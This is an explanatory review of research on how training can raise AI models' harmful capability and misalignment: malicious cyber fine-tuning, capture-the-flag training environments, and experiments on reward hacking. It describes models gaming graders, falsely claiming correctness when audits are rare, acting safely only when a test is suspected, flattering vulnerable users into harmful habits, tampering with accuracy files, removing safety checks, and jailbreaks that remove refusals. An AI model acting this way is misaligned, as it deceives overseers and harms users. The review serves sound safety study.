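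Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges that the agent solves at least once in k attempts, p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α describes how much the attempts differ. If every attempt is independent, α is 1, and an agent with a 10% chance per attempt would solve 72% of challenges within 12 attempts. Agents tend to repeat their mistakes, which lowers α. If α were 0.5, the same agent would solve only 31%.

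Based on the fitted curve, gpt-oss-120b would need an estimated 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. This number is rough because it is extrapolated far beyond the measured scores. Hundreds of attempts may be practical for a well-funded attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of open-source software, but they would probably attract attention on someone else's running system.

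### From test scores to a release decision

Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They considered both absolute risk, which is the harm the model could enable by itself, and marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people can already do with available models. On absolute risk, they argue that the trained model was mostly weaker than o3, which was below High. They judged the marginal risk to be small because other open-weight models scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

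Several of the limitations the developers list could mean that the real worst-case capability is higher than they measured. Their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents used simple tools, and other research had obtained better results by letting an agent delegate parts of a task to helper agents. The tests mostly measured skills needed for harmful work as a proxy for the work itself.

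OpenAI compared its maliciously trained version of gpt-oss-120b with rival open-weight models as released, without giving them the same training. This probably exaggerates gpt-oss-120b's lead, which somewhat strengthens the case that the marginal risk is small.

The case about absolute risk is weaker on the criteria for the High level. METR asked for clear criteria in its review, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them or explain its reasons for them. METR classes this request as only partly addressed. It was one of METR's 17 recommendations, which OpenAI's rules limited to things OpenAI could do within 14 business days. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight.

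The comparison with o3 depends on how far o3 was from the High threshold. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Outsiders can check that the trained model was weaker than o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, but they can't check whether o3 was well below the threshold or just under it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved its text before publication. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions stayed the same.

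Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a different weakness of marginal risk, which is that a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous level. Suppose ten developers take turns releasing a model that scores two points higher than the best one available. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the last model scores 20 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

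### Public environments for cyber agents

OpenAI kept its trained models and the details of its method private, but other researchers have published environments that teach agents the same kind of skill. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 658 capture-the-flag challenges from a public archive for teaching security. An expert can take up to an hour to set up one challenge by hand. Zhuo and colleagues had a language model write the set-up files, and preparing a challenge then took half a second on average. 98% of the challenges passed their automatic checks in three separate runs.

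Zhuo and colleagues used the environment to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted the challenges, sometimes with hints from published solutions. The researchers kept 486 successful attempts, removed the hints, and trained three smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the attempts.

An earlier project also led by Zhuo, *Cyber-Zero* (2025), did without running environments altogether. Language models simulated the attempts, including the responses of the system under attack. The models in both projects took the same three tests, with 323 challenges in total, and solved these percentages in a single attempt:

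| Model | Before training | CTF-Dojo, 486 examples | Cyber-Zero, 9,464 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 18.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 |

Training on 486 examples from real environments improved the largest model nearly as much as training on 9,464 simulated ones. The smaller models gained noticeably more from the larger set. About half of Qwen3-32B's improvement with CTF-Dojo came from the easiest test, which uses puzzles for high-school students. On Cybench, which uses professional challenges, its score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, or from two to seven of the 40 challenges.

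Qwen3-32B also ended slightly ahead of the models it had imitated, which scored 30.3% and 24.5%. Zhuo and colleagues kept only successful attempts, some of which benefited from human solutions, so the training examples were better than the two models' usual work. A developer estimating how far others can improve a model therefore can't assume that it will stay below the model that supplies its examples.

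These gains look very different from OpenAI's result, but both can be right. Zhuo and colleagues started with models that they believed lacked training data for agent work. gpt-oss-120b had already received a great deal of such training, and its remaining mistakes were mostly general ones. Specialised training seems to add most where the original developer left a gap in training. But the experiments also used different models and tests, so nobody has tested this explanation in isolation.

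Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked what an attacker could gain with very little money and no help from a stronger model. They limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end H100 processor, which cost less than $36. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and the main test had 36 high-school cybersecurity challenges. They tried giving the agent more attempts, longer attempts, rewritten instructions and a redesigned procedure. They also tried self-training, in which the model learns to imitate its own successes.

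Within that budget, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% in a single attempt to over 81%. The greatest gain came from letting the model revise its instructions after each failure and try again. No parameters changed, and part of the gain came from having more attempts.

Self-training also helped, but less. Wei and colleagues trained the model on only 33 of its own successful attempts, and it then did better on new challenges of the same kind. After longer training, its solutions were less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts. The researchers expect training to matter more against a system that remembers earlier attempts, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords. An attacker can't keep retrying against such a system, so they have to improve the agent beforehand.

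All three research groups acknowledge that attackers could use their work. Zhuo and colleagues argue that automated testing lets developers find and repair weaknesses before someone else exploits them, and the impact statement of *Cyber-Zero* makes the same argument. Both papers also acknowledge that their work makes it easier to train a capable agent. Wei and colleagues defend their work as a correction to safety tests that examine only the unmodified agent and so underestimate what an attacker could do by modifying it for a few dollars.

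The case for safety testing follows directly from their results. The case for better defence is harder to assess, because the other two projects measure how often an agent captures a flag, not how many weaknesses a defender finds and repairs or whether defenders gain more than attackers. CTF-Dojo trains agents to detect and exploit weaknesses, which helps a defender only if someone then repairs them.

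### Open-weight models in 2026

The cyber results for gpt-oss-120b are now mainly of historical interest. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares two newer open-weight models with closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

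AISI's main cyber range is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. At advertised prices, one run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models of similar ability.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, got further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The networks in this evaluation differ from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but in 2025 no model in OpenAI's comparison finished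 even an easy range without hints.

The range is often easier to attack than a real network because it has no active defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and has a route to the goal built in on purpose. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

Kimi K3 did less well on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code they choose, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes had switched off the closed models' external safeguards for the comparison, so ordinary users would have more difficulty getting such attacks from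 them.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, and its parameters are now public, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An attacker interested in cyber operations would therefore gain little from anti-refusal training. Neither assessment tested how much skill further training could add. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. Retraining Kimi K3 would need far more hardware than OpenAI's experiment, since the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

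Some evidence suggests that agents can now do more in biology than answer written questions. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that they could perform initial interactions with biological tools, which might reduce the expertise a malicious user needs.

Meta took a different approach from OpenAI's when it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, in August 2026. The model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describes no malicious fine-tuning. Meta rated the cyber risk as moderate or lower, which it inferred from the model being broadly weaker than Muse Spark, a model with the same rating. For biology, Meta did run tests, including one on obstacles that real attackers would face, and compared the model with larger open-weight ones. Muse Glimmer scored 80.2%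 on ProtocolQA and 37.0% on a virology test, against 81.9% and 48.0% for Kimi K3.

Comparing models as released takes far fewer resources than training each one as an attacker would, and it may be good enough when the gap between them is wide. But further training can change the ranking, as it did when Qwen3-32B overtook DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the capture-the-flag tests.

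## Experiments in which flawed environments teach harmful behaviour

An environment can accidentally teach a harmful shortcut if the model finds the shortcut during training and it earns at least as much reward as honest work. Researchers study this by building environments with a known flaw, training a model in them with ordinary RL and counting how often it exploits the flaw. Some have also tested whether a model that learns to cheat in one narrow way starts to misbehave elsewhere.

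### Four planted loopholes

In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), a team under Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research trained models in four environments that it calls vulnerability games. An article for general readers, IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, describes how each one works:

| Game | Intended task | Shortcut the models learnt |
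|---|---|---|
| Context-conditional compliance | Respond safely to harmful and harmless requests | Behaving safely only when the writing style suggests a test |
| Audited self-grading | Answer a question and report whether the answer is right | Always claiming to be right, because audits are rare |
| Proxy metric gaming | Summarise a text | Copying text, because the score counts overlapping words |
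| Reward tampering | Submit a working program | Changing a score field in the submission |

The self-grading game shows the incentive most clearly. The model answers a question and then states whether its answer is right, and an occasional audit checks the statement. In an invented example, claiming to be right earns one point, unless an audit finds the claim false and the model loses a point. Admitting an error earns nothing. If audits cover one attempt in ten, a false claim earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, more than admitting the error would. To make false claims score worse than admissions, the developer would have to audit more than half of all attempts, or raise the penalty above nine points while still auditing one in ten.

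A developer who watches only the model's accuracy would miss the change. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly could go from reporting all 40 of its errors to reporting none, and its accuracy would still be 60%. Chen's team found that in some cases ordinary performance held steady or improved as the exploit became more common.

Models found the exploits in the self-grading and compliance games by chance, and reward then led them to use the exploits more often. Copying in the summary game earned reward from the start. Other models also learnt the exploits through supervised fine-tuning on a cheating model's output. In several cases, exploits learnt through RL were more persistent than those learnt by imitation.

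IBM Research's article describes the exploits as general skills that carry over to new tasks, but according to the paper's more cautious abstract, they transfer in "structured but limited ways". IBM Research also writes that such problems can arise when the reward function is correct, but in at least three of the games the scoring itself rewards the shortcut.

The researchers planted the loopholes, so the games don't measure how often developers leave similar ones in real environments. But they show that a model can exploit such a loophole without being told to cheat.

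### Users who want approval for a bad idea

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) uses an exploit that works on only half of the simulated users. These users, called gameable, reward a model for approving of something harmful, while the other half reward it for sound advice. A model can do well with both groups by learning to tell them apart and misleading only the gameable users.

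They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments. One of them, Therapy Talk, works like this:

1. The model plays a therapy chatbot and receives notes on a patient, along with a message. In one example, a marketing manager who drinks to cope with stress asks about having a glass of wine to help her focus on a project. If the patient is gameable, the notes describe her as easily persuaded.
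2. The model writes five answers.
3. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rates each answer from 1 to 10 as the patient would. For a gameable patient, its instructions include what she hopes to hear, such as a reason to justify drinking.
4. GRPO strengthens the answers with above-average ratings. A full run has 300 steps with two messages each, which makes 3,000 answers.
5. A third model, GPT-4.1-mini, rates how strongly the answers encourage the harmful behaviour, also from 1 to 10. These ratings don't affect training.

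The main result is how much more encouragement gameable users receive on average than other users. If gameable patients get answers rated 6 on average and the others get 2, the gap is 4. Eshuijs and colleagues use the largest gap a model reaches during training.

In the second environment, Action Advice, a general chatbot advises people who are considering a harmful habit for the first time. It has no notes about them, so only their writing style shows who is looking for approval. In one example, a trained chatbot tells an aspiring fashion model to go ahead and smoke to stay thin, but offers a cautious new parent other ways to manage stress. In the third environment, Political Question-Answer, the exploit is to echo the user's political views.

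The effect of model size reversed between environments. This table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive number means that larger or more capable models had a larger gap, and so exploited gameable users more:

| Environment | Correlation with model size | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| Action Advice | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Political Question-Answer | +0.72 | +0.76 |

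Eleven models is a small sample for a correlation, but the results for the two advice environments hold when any one model is left out. In the political environment, leaving out one model can reduce the correlation with size to 0.12.

### What reversed the effect of size

Therapy Talk and Action Advice are similar enough that Eshuijs and colleagues could turn Action Advice into Therapy Talk in stages. They first told the chatbot that it was a therapist, which alone removed the tendency of larger models to do more harm. They then added notes about the users' vulnerability, which made little further difference. When they also gave all users the same writing style, the correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk.

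Larger models therefore seem better at following an explicit cue to be careful and at detecting from someone's tone that they want approval. The environment determines which ability matters more. The therapist instruction is easy to add, but the evidence that it works comes from one environment with small models, and the researchers tested it to explain the reversal rather than as a safeguard.

To test whether size itself protected the larger models in Therapy Talk, researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter base models that had no chat or safety training. Both exploited gameable patients about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size exploited them little or not at all. A model with good safety training seldom produces harmful answers, so GRPO has few to reinforce.

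This comparison supports the idea that safety training reduced harm in Therapy Talk, although base models also lack the rest of a chat model's training. The researchers didn't train base models in the other two environments, so the comparison doesn't apply there. The effect of size and capability reversed in those environments, but safety training may still have reduced the harm.

A developer would find it hard to predict which models are at risk. The Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began Therapy Talk with no gap. The 4-billion model still had none halfway through training, but then worsened sharply and became worse than the two smallest models. A short trial run would not have shown this change. Of seven existing safety tests, only one for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, strongly predicted the outcome, and only in Action Advice.

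All 11 models are also small and several generations old. Eshuijs and colleagues chose them because an earlier study had scored them on the safety benchmarks. They leave open whether the reversal occurs in the largest models.

### Campaign statements and social media posts

The sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain* were one of three experiments. El and Zou also trained the same two models to write campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. They used the same two training methods as before, with simulated voters or readers in place of customers, and GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content. In this table, the first percentage after training is for imitating the winning texts, and the second is for also learning to predict the audience's comments:

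| Content found | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 6.97 / 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 / 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 30.01 / 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 / 24.97 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 / 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 / 5.53 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.69 / 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 / 1.37 |

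Instructions to stay truthful again did not prevent disinformation. It nearly tripled in Qwen's posts, which won 57.5% of comparisons with those of the untrained version. Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52 to 53% of comparisons, but their disinformation fell by 15 to 29%. Competing for attention therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful. The two models ended with similar rates of disinformation, and Qwen's large relative increase is partly due to its low starting point.

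Some of the disinformation may also result from carelessness. In one example, the source reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. That is a false statement about a serious event, but it's hard to see how it would attract more readers.

The 4.9% gain in vote share and the 22.3% increase in disinformation that the abstract pairs come from different models. The vote gain is from Llama. The disinformation figure is from Qwen, whose vote share rose by only 2.4 percentage points with the method that produced that figure. Votes and disinformation did rise together within each model, so the qualitative claim about elections still holds.

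### Simulated users and model judges

In these two studies, people replaced the simulated audience only for Llama's sales pitches; the voters and social media users were all simulated. El and Zou asked participants which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so its greater appeal was not limited to simulated customers. El and Zou didn't test whether false claims made the descriptions more appealing.

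Eshuijs and colleagues checked their judge of harm by rating 150 answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them. The judge's ratings matched those of the three researchers about as well as the researchers' ratings matched each other. In the two advice environments, the judge gave lower harm ratings than the researchers did, averaging 1.7 against 2.1 in Therapy Talk and 2.5 against 3.3 in Action Advice on a five-point scale. Its ratings are good enough to compare models, but they probably understate how harmful the answers were.

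The simulated users are less reliable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the same users that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had played, its ratings came within one point of Llama's in only 12% of cases. Training with a different simulated user might therefore have rewarded different behaviour.

The researchers also found that, among the answers to gameable users, the degree of harm accounted for 65% of the variation in reward in the political environment, 29% in Action Advice and only 5% in Therapy Talk. In the two advice environments, asking the user questions raised the reward, while cautious phrases and referrals to a professional lowered it. A model could therefore please a gameable patient without encouraging the harmful habit, which may be how the larger models earned high rewards in Therapy Talk.

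### Harm that earns no reward

A model can do damage during training even when the reward has no loophole. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary programming problems with a sound grader that ran each program against test cases. They also put a background story in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In one story, a file records the model's accuracy, and its developers may abandon the model if the results are poor.

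In each training attempt, the model reads the story and the programming problem and writes a program. The training software runs the program and computes the reward from the test results. If the program also contains a line that changes the accuracy file, the file really changes, but the model gets no reward for it. Automatic checks look for such acts, including deleting another model's files, using up the computer's memory and sending private data to an outside server.

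Zhang and colleagues wrote 108 system prompts. A third asked for the harmful act outright, a third hinted at it, and a third gave only background information. They tested eight models, with 20 training steps by default, and counted a run as risky if at least one harmful act occurred. These are the percentages for four of the models:

| Model | Explicit instruction | Hint | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
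| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 20.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The 74.4% for Llama is the share of runs in which it produced at least one harmful program. Each run includes many attempts, so this is not the share of its programs that did harm. Llama was also an outlier, as no other model exceeded 30% when given only background information.

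Models that reasoned before answering seemed to concentrate on the programming problem and ignore the story. This protection disappeared when Zhang and colleagues turned the models into agents that had to search a folder for their task and found the story in another file there. With background information only, the percentage rose from 5.8 to 69.2 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning and from 3.3 to 84.2 for the 4-billion-parameter version. The file's name marked it as important, which probably added to its influence.

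Harmful acts sometimes emerged even when the models were not told the story during RL. In a small simulation, Zhang and colleagues first trained Llama on 100 documents, some of which gave the background, for example as company news. During later RL, the system prompt gave only an invented model name and company name. No harmful acts occurred when 10% of the documents contained the background, but they began to appear at 30%. A real training corpus is vastly larger, so reaching such a share, whether by attack or by accident, would take far more text.

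The training probably did not teach the models any of this. In a longer run of 60 steps, with a prompt that explicitly asked Llama to leak data, the share of harmful programs fell quickly and then levelled off just above zero. Llama tended to write the harmful code instead of a solution, so it failed the tests and received less reward. A more skilful model could write both and keep its reward. When the researchers added a second reward for following instructions, the share of harmful programs rose. The harmful behaviour thus came from the prompt, and RL strengthened or weakened it depending on what was rewarded.

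To test refusal training as a remedy, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on refusals to 100 harmful questions, plus 100 ordinary answers to keep the models from refusing everything. This reduced risky runs considerably for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B but hardly at all for Llama. Training Llama on harmful answers lowered its risk score, which would be surprising if weak refusals were the only problem. A model can learn to refuse dangerous questions without learning to avoid interfering with other people's files.

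A sandbox limits the damage more directly by running the program in a closed-off part of the computer. But Zhang and colleagues point out that some sandboxes allow network access by default, and that a program can still stall training by using too much memory or time. They expect such acts to be sporadic currently, because these acts depend on particular background information.

### From a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour

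In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after supervised fine-tuning on insecure programs. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested at OpenAI whether reinforcement learning can cause it too.

Researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, in four subjects: programming, health, law and car maintenance. One grader rewarded accurate answers, and another rewarded inaccurate ones or insecure code. The second grader was deliberately flawed, like the harmful graders used in attacks that remove refusals, but the purpose here was to see how far the effects spread. The test had 44 questions outside the training tasks, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. An answer counted as misaligned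 if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Rewarding wrong answers produced such behaviour in many of the subjects. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had not received safety training, but safety training made no clear difference in similar experiments with supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in RL than in supervised fine-tuning because in RL the model learns from its own answers. The results from Therapy Talk fit this explanation.

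A reward is a single number, so it contains far less information than a written example. If rewarding bad car advice is enough to make a model malicious in general, the model probably already had some representation of a malicious character from its original training. The models' written reasoning is some evidence for this, since models rewarded for wrong advice referred more often to playing a character other than ChatGPT, in one case a "bad boy".

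Wang and colleagues also looked for this character inside GPT-4o, using a tool that separates a model's internal activations into features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in versions trained on bad answers. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to misalignment, but it comes from supervised training of GPT-4o, not the RL runs on o3-mini.

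A more realistic experiment used two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, both trained on programming tasks. One copy had a grader that didn't detect when the model altered the tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and attempted to cheat in close to 0% of cases. Better grading was the most direct remedy in any of these studies, though it requires the developer to know what to look for.

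Neither copy gave a misaligned answer to the 44 questions, which were designed to detect open malice. But learning to cheat had made one copy more likely than the other to deceive, by answering confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have, and to sabotage oversight, by removing safety checks that got in the way of its goal.

According to Eshuijs and colleagues, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward hacking in the company's production environments led to misbehaviour in safety tests and realistic agent tasks. It also reports that successful remedies included more varied safety training and inoculation prompting. Both companies studied closed models, so outsiders can't retrain them to find out what determines how far the misbehaviour spreads.

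Wang and colleagues found that a little further training can reverse emergent misalignment. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. On a broader test, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The researchers tried this only on a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and exploits learnt through RL can be harder to remove, as they were in the vulnerability games.

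Monitoring the feature for dubious characters could give developers an earlier warning. In supervised runs that mixed good and bad examples, misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad. It was also more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tasks, even though that model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions.

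### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

All these remedies depend on finding the flaw or repairing the model afterwards. Inoculation prompting instead leaves the flawed training signal in place and changes the training prompt to ask for the undesired behaviour. The developer removes that request after training, and ideally the model then stops showing the behaviour.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in supervised fine-tuning. In their programming experiment, every training example contained a program that returned the expected result for the one visible test without solving the problem. They added to each prompt an instruction to write code that works only on that test. They then gave the trained model ordinary prompts and checked its programs against two more tests it hadn't seen.

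The inoculated model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same examples without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, it even solved more problems than before training, although every training example was a cheat. It had apparently still learnt the correct format and syntax from them. Unrelated instructions, such as one about which programming language to avoid, worked much less well, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

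The method also reduced sycophancy, harassment in online replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, but it can be sensitive to wording. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct prevented sycophancy much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

A plausible explanation is that training changes a model less when the prompt already makes the example unsurprising. If the prompt asks for a cheat, the model can produce one without adopting cheating as a general habit. In line with this, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the explanation is incomplete, because inoculation also worked on the base model in the main programming experiment, which didn't cheat when asked to.

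In reinforcement learning, an instruction to cheat would presumably make the model cheat more often in its own attempts and earn more reward for it. Wichers and colleagues propose using the ordinary prompt while the model makes its attempts and adding the instruction only when updating the model. They left this version for later research.

Inoculation may also hide misalignment without removing it. Tan and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code if the system prompt during training described the model as malicious and evil. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) applied the same treatment to GPT-4.1 and then varied the system prompt in the tests. The inoculated model still gave misaligned answers under several system prompts, including a harmless one. Training had linked the bad behaviour to a context, and the link extended beyond the exact words used in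 training. Developers who rely on inoculation therefore need to test a model with the kinds of system prompt that customers will write, since a model can look safe when tested without one.

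## What ordinary agent training does to refusals and harmful actions

Most training environments have neither a planted loophole nor a harmful task. The agent practises tasks such as finding a product, repairing a program or looking up a fact. Several research groups have tested whether agents carry out more harmful tasks after such training, and usually the agents do. This may be because they refuse less often or because they have become better at using their tools.

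### Fake tools and harmless twins

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) presents 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task requires two to eight fake tools, which are short programs that imitate a search engine, an email account or a terminal and have no effect outside the test.

In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger and order a fake passport. The grader checks whether the agent used all the required tools, used them in the right order, wrote to the right address and asked for the right document. Only the last check needs a language model. An agent that passes some of the checks gets partial credit. A separate judge looks for refusals in all of the agent's messages, because agents sometimes decline after several tool calls.

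An agent can also get a low harm score because it uses tools badly. GPT-3.5 Turbo often invented the details it passed to a tool, or called two tools at once when one needed the other's result. To measure skill separately, Andriushchenko and colleagues paired every harmful task with a similar harmless one. The passport task, for example, is paired with reporting a lost passport to a consulate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 13.5% on the harmful tasks and refused 85.2% of them. A jailbreak prompt raised its score to 68.7%. On the tasks it didn't refuse under that prompt, it scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on harmless versions of the tasks. Its low initial score was therefore due to refusals, and the jailbreak removed most of them without making the agent less competent. The scores are out of date, but comparing harmful tasks with harmless versions is still a good way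 to tell whether an agent scores low because it refuses or because it lacks skill.

The fake tools make the tasks easier than real crimes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the scores as proxies for harm. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) comes closer to real use. The agent operates a computer, which the grader then inspects. For example, if the task was to switch off the firewall, the grader runs a command to check whether it is inactive.

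### Harm inside an ordinary request

Newer tests cover harm that nobody asked for. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), every instruction is harmless, but the agent may be sent to a phishing site or may forward a document that turns out to contain passwords. *OSGuard* (2026) also uses harmless instructions and checks the system's final state to see whether the agent finished the task unsafely. In *AgentHazard* (2026), the harm builds up over steps that each look plausible.

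*SEAM* (2026) has the strictest definition. The instruction and each screen must be harmless on their own, but carrying out the instruction must be harmful given all the screens together. Suppose a user asks an agent to order a particular cake for a colleague's birthday. The agent has to connect one page that mentions the colleague's nut allergy with another that lists almonds among the cake's ingredients.

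Counting refusals is little use in such a test, because the request is fine and the agent should help, but in a way that avoids the harm. An agent that causes harm may have missed the problem, or noticed it and gone ahead. *SEAM* separates these cases with a control version in which one sentence states the harm and every page stays the same. If the agent avoids the harm only in the control version, it had trouble putting the facts together.

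### Whether agents notice a test

A capable agent that recognises a website as a mock-up might behave more carefully than it would on a real one, or it might comply more readily because nothing seems to be at stake. The vulnerability games showed that a model can learn to behave safely only when the writing style suggests a test, but those games rewarded it for doing so. They therefore don't show how often this problem distorts tests such as AgentHarm.

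Andriushchenko and colleagues keep 30% of their tasks private. This guards against models having been trained on the tasks, but a model could still recognise an unfamiliar task as artificial.

Testing the same agent before and after training partly controls for the mock-up's artificial look, which is the same both times. But training can change how the agent responds to that artificiality. An agent that has practised on hundreds of simulated websites, where finishing the task was always right, may treat the mock-up as more practice. Researchers can't tell from refusal and completion rates whether this happened. They would need to vary how realistic the setting looks while keeping the harmful task the same.

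### Harmless web and coding data

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained agents on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing and coding. They used supervised fine-tuning, not RL, on three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For coding, they also trained two closed models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

To test the web agents, they built WebDojo, a set of seven simulated websites with tasks such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse. A rule checks the final page to see whether the agent succeeded. For the coding agents, they used RedCode-Exec, which runs the agents' programs in a sandbox and covers acts such as deleting system files. This table gives percentages before and after training. The last column is calculated from the two before it and shows how often the agents completed a harmful task that they hadn't refused:

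| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Completed if not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 | 35 → 67 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 28 → 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 | 15 → 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 | 51 → 68 |
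| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 | 73 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 | 62 → 89 |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 | 50 → 67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 | 63 → 80 |

All eight agents completed more harmful tasks after training, although the training data contained none. One trained web agent uploaded a file of sensitive medical information even though the page warned users not to share private data.

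### Lost refusals or greater skill

Hahm and colleagues describe the result as a loss of safety, but the reasons differ between agents. Before training, the Qwen web agent refused only two of the 63 harmful tasks and completed nine. It tried and failed at the other 52, so it mostly avoided harm because it lacked skill. After training, it refused eight and completed 36, so a drop in refusals can't explain why it completed more harmful tasks.

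Both explanations apply to GLM. Its web agent refused about as rarely as before but became twice as good at the tasks it attempted. Its coding agent was no better at the tasks it attempted, and completed more tasks only because it had almost stopped refusing.

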